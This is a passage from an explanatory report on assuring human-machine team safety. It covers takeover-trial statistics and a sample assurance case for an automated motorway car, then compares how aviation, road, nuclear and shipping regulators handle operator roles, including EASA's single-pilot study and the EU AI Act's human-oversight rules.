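Some weaknesses arise before any calculation. Analysts rely largely on expert judgement to decide which human failures to include, and *InSight-R* (2025) criticises this process as hard to reproduce. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) states that established methods model a single operator and have no built-in way to represent team interaction.

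Human reliability analysis can still help a designer see which steps contribute most to the risk. It gives much weaker support to a claim that drivers watching a film miss 1 percent of the car's failures, because THERP's correction covers how one human action affects another and does not cover how the car's failure affects the driver's.

### Checking every combination of states

With a formal model, an engineer can check every situation the model allows instead of testing a sample. The engineer describes the car as a set of modes, with rules for moving between them, and describes the driver's beliefs in the same way. A program called a model checker then searches all the combinations that can arise.

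A small model of the motorway car might have four modes (off, driving, requesting a takeover and stopping), two possible driver beliefs about who is driving, and hands either on or off the wheel. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In the most dangerous one, the automation is off, the driver's hands are off the wheel and the driver believes the car is driving.

The model checker might find that this combination can arise when the driver bumps the wheel while reaching for a drink, the car treats the bump as an override and switches off its automation, and only a small symbol on the dashboard changes. The engineer could require a firmer grip for an override and add a chime. If a second search reaches the dangerous combination only when the driver fails to hear the chime, the engineer can run a trial to measure how often drivers miss it.

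The proof covers only the model of the driver. Real people forget, misunderstand and hold half-formed beliefs, and a model that includes more of this behaviour quickly becomes too large to search. Larger teams are even harder to prove safe. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no current method links the safety properties wanted of a whole human-machine team to software requirements that engineers can verify.

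### Trials with real crews

Designers of nuclear control rooms finish with integrated system validation, in which trained crews operate the completed control room in a full-scope simulator. The crews work through normal operations, plant emergencies, and failures of the displays or automation. The designers set the pass criteria beforehand, such as how quickly the crew must isolate a leak.

The great advantage of testing the crew and the automation together is that nobody has to estimate separately how much their failures depend on each other. If a misleading display confuses both the automation and the crew, they fail together in the trial, as they would in the plant. Tests of single components can miss such problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which simulations of a complete driving system revealed safety violations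 that separate tests of its software had not.

The survey also describes a useful way to measure a safety monitor's contribution. The assessor runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then counts the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened needlessly. A car manufacturer could assess drivers the same way by replaying each simulated failure without the driver's actions. The replay would separate the crashes that drivers prevented from those they caused, and from events that would have ended safely either way.

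Validation is an effective way to expose a design that crews cannot use, but it involves too few crews to show that the failure rate is low. A 20-crew test of an update has the same limitation.

### How many takeovers a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that drivers miss fewer than 1 percent of failures. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of *n* independent takeovers without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299, so the manufacturer needs 299 takeovers without a miss to make the claim at 95 percent confidence. If the test plan allows one miss, it needs 473 takeovers. To claim a miss rate below 0.1 percent, the manufacturer needs almost 3,000 takeovers without a miss.

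Zhao and colleagues explain that the 95 percent means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the claim is true. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a degree of belief from before the test.

Zhao and colleagues propose a cautious way to include it. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the rate is no higher than some target *ε*, and then assumes the least favourable pattern of beliefs consistent with that statement. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a limit *p* is at least

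*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

If the assessor is already 80 percent confident that drivers miss no more than 0.1 percent of failures, the manufacturer needs 173 takeovers to reach 95 percent confidence in a miss rate below 1 percent. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 50 percent, the manufacturer needs 326. Zhao and colleagues designed the method for vehicles, where strong prior confidence can come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified. Nobody can verify a driver that way, so strong prior confidence in drivers would need good evidence from earlier trials.

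All of these numbers assume that takeovers are independent. Testing 30 drivers ten times each would break that assumption, because a driver who copes once will probably cope again. Suppose that one driver in 50 always misses a failure and the others never do, so that the true miss rate is 2 percent. A group of 30 drivers has a 55 percent chance of including nobody who misses, and the car would then pass with 300 perfect takeovers. With 300 different drivers tested once each, the chance of passing is about 0.2 percent.

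The manufacturer also has to stage failures, because at one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 real ones would take about three million hours of driving. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the car fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes only about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Measuring the car and the driver separately therefore saves a great deal of driving, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the staged failures match real ones.

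Logs of takeovers on public roads are weak evidence that a car and its driver are safe together. According to Zhao and colleagues, drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger. At other times neither the car nor the driver notices a hazard, and luck prevents a crash. The log does not record these misses. Takeovers may therefore become less frequent because the car is improving or because its drivers are noticing less.

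A test result also applies only to the version tested. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) calls for new trials with people after every meaningful software change, but says researchers still have to define "meaningful". A sensible starting definition would be any change that should trigger retraining, such as one that gives the machine a new way to fail.

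### A sample assurance case

An assurance case for the motorway car could bring these results together. Its main claim might be that on German motorways, in daylight and at up to 95 km/h, the car and its driver together have fewer than two uncorrected dangerous failures in a million hours. Four smaller claims support it:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Measurement that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
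| Allocation | The driver has to deal only with failures that the car announces at least 10 seconds ahead | STPA, and warning times from staged failures | An announced failure in use with less than 10 seconds' warning |
| Machine training | The car fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of its failures are silent | 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and 299 staged faults, all announced | Fleet records that show a higher rate of either kind |
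| Human training | Newly trained drivers miss fewer than 1% of announced failures | 299 drivers who each face one unexpected failure, with no misses | Any miss in this trial, or in a repeat after an update |
| Continuing ability | The same holds after a year of ownership | The same trial with 299 owners who have had the car for a year | Drivers asleep or unresponsive at more than 1% of real requests |

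If 1 percent of failures are silent and drivers miss all the silent ones, silent failures contribute one uncorrected failure per million hours. Announced failures contribute almost one more, which gives the limit of two.

The calculation holds only if the staged failures resemble the real ones. If most real failures happen in spray, most of the staged ones should too. Also, an assessor who has 95 percent confidence in each of the three figures (the car's failure rate, the silent share and the drivers' miss rate) can count on only 85 percent confidence that all three hold.

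The silent share is probably the weakest entry, because engineers can stage only faults they have imagined, and those are the faults they are most likely to have taught the car to detect. One response is to add a simpler safety monitor. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes designs in which such a monitor provides the protection, so the assurance case depends less on trusting learned components. But the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues suggests that engineers would have to test the monitor again with each new version of the car.

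### The risk of confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case set out to show that a system is safe, so confirmation bias may lead them to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. A neat argument can make this bias more harmful by giving reviewers a reason to stop looking for contrary evidence.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

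Defenders of assurance cases can reply that engineers are just as prone to this bias without one, and that a written argument at least gives other people something to attack. This reply is convincing only if somebody does attack the argument. The manufacturer could have a separate team try to refute each claim, and reward it for what it finds. The last column of the sample case serves the same purpose if the manufacturer sets the limits before it sees the data. A team that keeps testing more takeovers after a miss until the result looks acceptable will often pass an unsafe car.

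Somebody must also review the measurements and have the authority to act on them. Uber's managers rarely reviewed their recordings of safety drivers. For the motorway car, the assurance case should name the person who will switch off automated driving across the fleet if one of the claims fails.

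## What do regulators require of operators' roles, training and monitoring?

A manufacturer can propose who should operate its system and how to train them, but a regulator usually has to agree. The National Academies report that America's aviation regulator normally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while its road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end.

The table compares four sectors, using European Union rules for aviation and American rules for nuclear power.

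| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Nuclear power | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the human role | Two licensed pilots in a jet airliner | A licensed driver | Licensed operators, with a minimum number per shift | A certified master and watchkeepers |
| Training | Training on the aircraft type, then regular checks | A driving test, usually taken once | Licence examination, then requalification | Certificates that seafarers renew |
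| Monitoring | Pilots watch each other and have limits on duty time | Drowsiness and distraction warnings in new European cars | Limits on working hours, drug and alcohol tests, observation by colleagues | Minimum rest and an alarm on the bridge |
| What must be shown before the role is reduced | Safety equivalent to two pilots | That the automated system meets its approval rules | That a smaller crew can run the plant safely | Safety expected of a conventional ship |

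These rules do not all have the same legal force. This was their status in October 2026:

| Rule or document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU requirement for two pilots | Binding |
| EU rules for one pilot in cruise | On hold |
| EU specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed |
| SAE's levels of driving automation | Voluntary |
| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | Binding in the countries that apply them |
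| EU drowsiness and distraction warnings | Binding for new cars |
| Britain's user-in-charge | In an act of 2024, with the full scheme planned for 2027 |
| US reactor staffing and operator licences | Binding |
| US guide to reviewing function allocation | Guidance for reviewers |
| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but not yet applicable |

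### Classes of automation

SAE's levels are a shared vocabulary that has legal force only where a country writes it into its own rules. Besides the levels already described, a Level 0 car may warn the driver or brake briefly in an emergency, a Level 1 car either steers or controls its speed, and a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere a person could. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the car to do and expects the driver to do, so a Level 3 label is not evidence that drivers can take over in time.

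The UN regulations set duties for each kind of system instead: Regulation 171 for driver assistance and Regulation 157 for the motorway car.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI by its relationship with the person using it. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
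| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A car that steers while its driver watches the road would fit EASA's Level 2. A car that lets its driver watch a film on the motorway would be closer to Level 3. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel would also be at Level 3, although its need for human help is quite different. An assessor would still have to ask what the person does when the machine reaches a limit.

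The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used another set of four classes when it began reviewing its rules in 2018. They run from crewed ships with automated functions, through remotely controlled ships with and without a crew aboard, to fully autonomous ships. Compared with the other two scales, this one more clearly separates where the operator is from how much the machine decides.

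### Who holds the role, and with what training

EU rules require two pilots in every commercial jet and in other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. American rules require at least four licensed operators on each shift at a nuclear plant with one running reactor. One of the senior operators must be in the control room, and a licensed operator at the controls.

At sea, the international STCW convention sets standards for training and watchkeeping. It applies to seafarers serving on board, so its wording doesn't cover someone who steers a ship from an office. An IMO working group agreed in 2022 that an autonomous ship should still have a human master, who might not need to be aboard. The agreement establishes who is responsible but doesn't specify what a master ashore should have practised.

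Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who sits where they could control the car but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. If the car issues a transition demand, this protection ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. For cars that need no user-in-charge, the act provides for licensed companies to oversee the journeys.

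The legal protection is fair, since the law allows the driver to look away. But neither the act nor UN Regulation 157 requires drivers to practise taking over before they use such a car, so a driver's first transition demand may come in traffic.

### What the monitoring rules measure

The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a drowsiness warning in every new car since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. The distraction system must warn a driver who looks away for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford driver's last three looks at the screen each lasted 1.6 seconds or less, below both limits. The regulation also requires the car to delete the monitoring data immediately after processing and forbids sharing the data with third parties.

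Regulation 157 sets a different test for the motorway car. Within 30 seconds, the car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it cannot, it warns the driver and, no more than 15 seconds later, issues a transition demand. A driver absorbed in a film could easily pass this check. The check can detect that a driver has fallen asleep, but it doesn't measure how quickly an awake driver will understand the traffic.

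Ships use a simpler device that requires the officer on watch to press a button or otherwise respond every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting. If the officer doesn't respond, an alarm sounds on the bridge and then in the cabin of the master or another officer. To limit fatigue before the watch begins, rules require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any week.

American nuclear rules limit most control-room operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 in a week. Plants test staff at random for drugs and alcohol and train them to recognise signs that a colleague is unfit for work. These measures are better suited to preventing or detecting fatigue and intoxication than a few minutes of inattention, which a second operator has to notice.

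### What must be shown before the human role is reduced

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* tells reviewers how to examine the division of work in a new control room. Designers must explain why they gave each function to people, automation or both. They must count monitoring automatic functions, and taking over when these fail, as part of the operators' work, and consider whether all the operators' duties fit together. These requirements are close to those Feigh and Pritchett proposed.

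A plant needs separate approval to run with fewer operators than the rules require. In 2021, after simulator trials with crews, the NRC accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. The smaller crew was easier to defend because NuScale had already designed the reactors to shut down and cool themselves without operator action in the accidents they must withstand.

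The IMO has adopted a code for autonomous ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, designers and operators must achieve the safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. The code covers cargo ships, which must also comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. A draft of the code covered remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they had a crew aboard, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

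The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In December, an IMO working group is due to start planning a period for gathering experience. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The delay before the mandatory version applies is useful only if shipowners report near misses and failed interventions as well as successful voyages.

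### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Manufacturers have proposed a similar reduction in aviation, in which one pilot would fly the cruise while the other rests. Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for this between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would still be present for take-off and landing, and EASA calls the arrangement extended minimum-crew operations. This differs from flying a whole journey with one pilot, which Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* says the agency had ruled out for this decade.

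Reuters reports that the proposal barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. The industry hoped it would ease a labour shortage, and Airbus argued that crews could organise their time in the cockpit better. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the plan was meant to stretch the limits on flying time and that the industry would next seek flights with a single pilot throughout.

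EASA's guidance on controlled rest already allows a pilot to nap in flight for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Under the proposal, the other pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

EASA commissioned a study to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the two arrangements in about 25 scenarios, including an engine failure, a fuel leak and a sick passenger. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures.

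A second pilot can notice when the first becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to recognise subtle incapacitation in a colleague. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. They excluded heart and brain recordings because they expected pilots to reject invasive equipment. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, except on cargo flights, which have no cabin crew. If incapacitation is equally likely at any moment, the average delay before the next visit is 7.5 minutes. Even if the visitor recognises the problem at once, that is five times the average for a fellow pilot in the experiment.

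The pilot left alone may also become drowsy. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported boredom throughout, and their workload stayed comfortable or lower.

Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew, because grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Crews in the A320 experiment handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a pilot woken by the emergency. Pilots also found it unrealistic to keep a newly woken colleague, especially the captain, out of decisions for a fixed time.

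A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The researchers could not say whether this was feasible.

Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions either. In the A350 experiment, one pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport during a medical emergency. The crew corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a second pilot can catch errors as well as share the work. Pilots who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited.

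Toilet breaks were also a problem. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between breaks, so many would need one before a 150-minute period ended.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety, though they did not measure a higher accident rate. The A320 experiment had few participants, and the manufacturers gave no details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. But the applicants wanted to remove an existing safeguard and had to show that they had replaced it, so the missing details are a good reason to refuse.

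The study is less convincing on costs. The stated aim is to reduce the number of pilots required on long-haul flights, but the study assumes that limits on flying time will stay the same and finds no expected economic benefit. If the limits changed, airlines might save money, but pilots might work longer. The study therefore did not fully examine the change that the European Cockpit Association feared most.

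Pilots welcomed the result but did not consider the matter closed. A statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* calls the result a firm reminder but "not a final verdict". EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) now lists the rulemaking task as on hold, under a new title about advanced cockpit technology.

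EASA wants such technology to be shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flights before anyone reconsiders crew size. This order is sensible because a second pilot is present if an alertness monitor misses something. But these flights cannot show how a tired pilot behaves after two hours alone, so a later proposal for a smaller crew would still need trials of that situation.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

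The EU AI Act applies across sectors. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
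- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements are sensible, but Article 14 sets no limit on how often an overseer may miss a failure or how long an intervention may take. Mosier's experiment with pilots suggests that knowing about automation bias does little to protect against it. A provider would need to tell overseers that the system can be wrong and also measure what they do when it is.

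As adopted in 2024, the act applies directly to AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices, if those products need an independent assessment. It also covers safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, which could include some software in a power station. For aircraft, cars and marine equipment, lawmakers instead have to take the act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector, so Article 14 does not apply directly to the motorway car.

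An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI to carry these requirements into its aviation rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2. They include human factors as well as evidence about the software. EASA plans to decide on them in 2027, with changes to the rules for particular parts of aviation extending into 2028.

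EASA's conference paper warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That question is harder to answer at Level 3. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance exploring operations where the person is remote or absent. Designers of such a system would have to show that it can reach a safe state without help.
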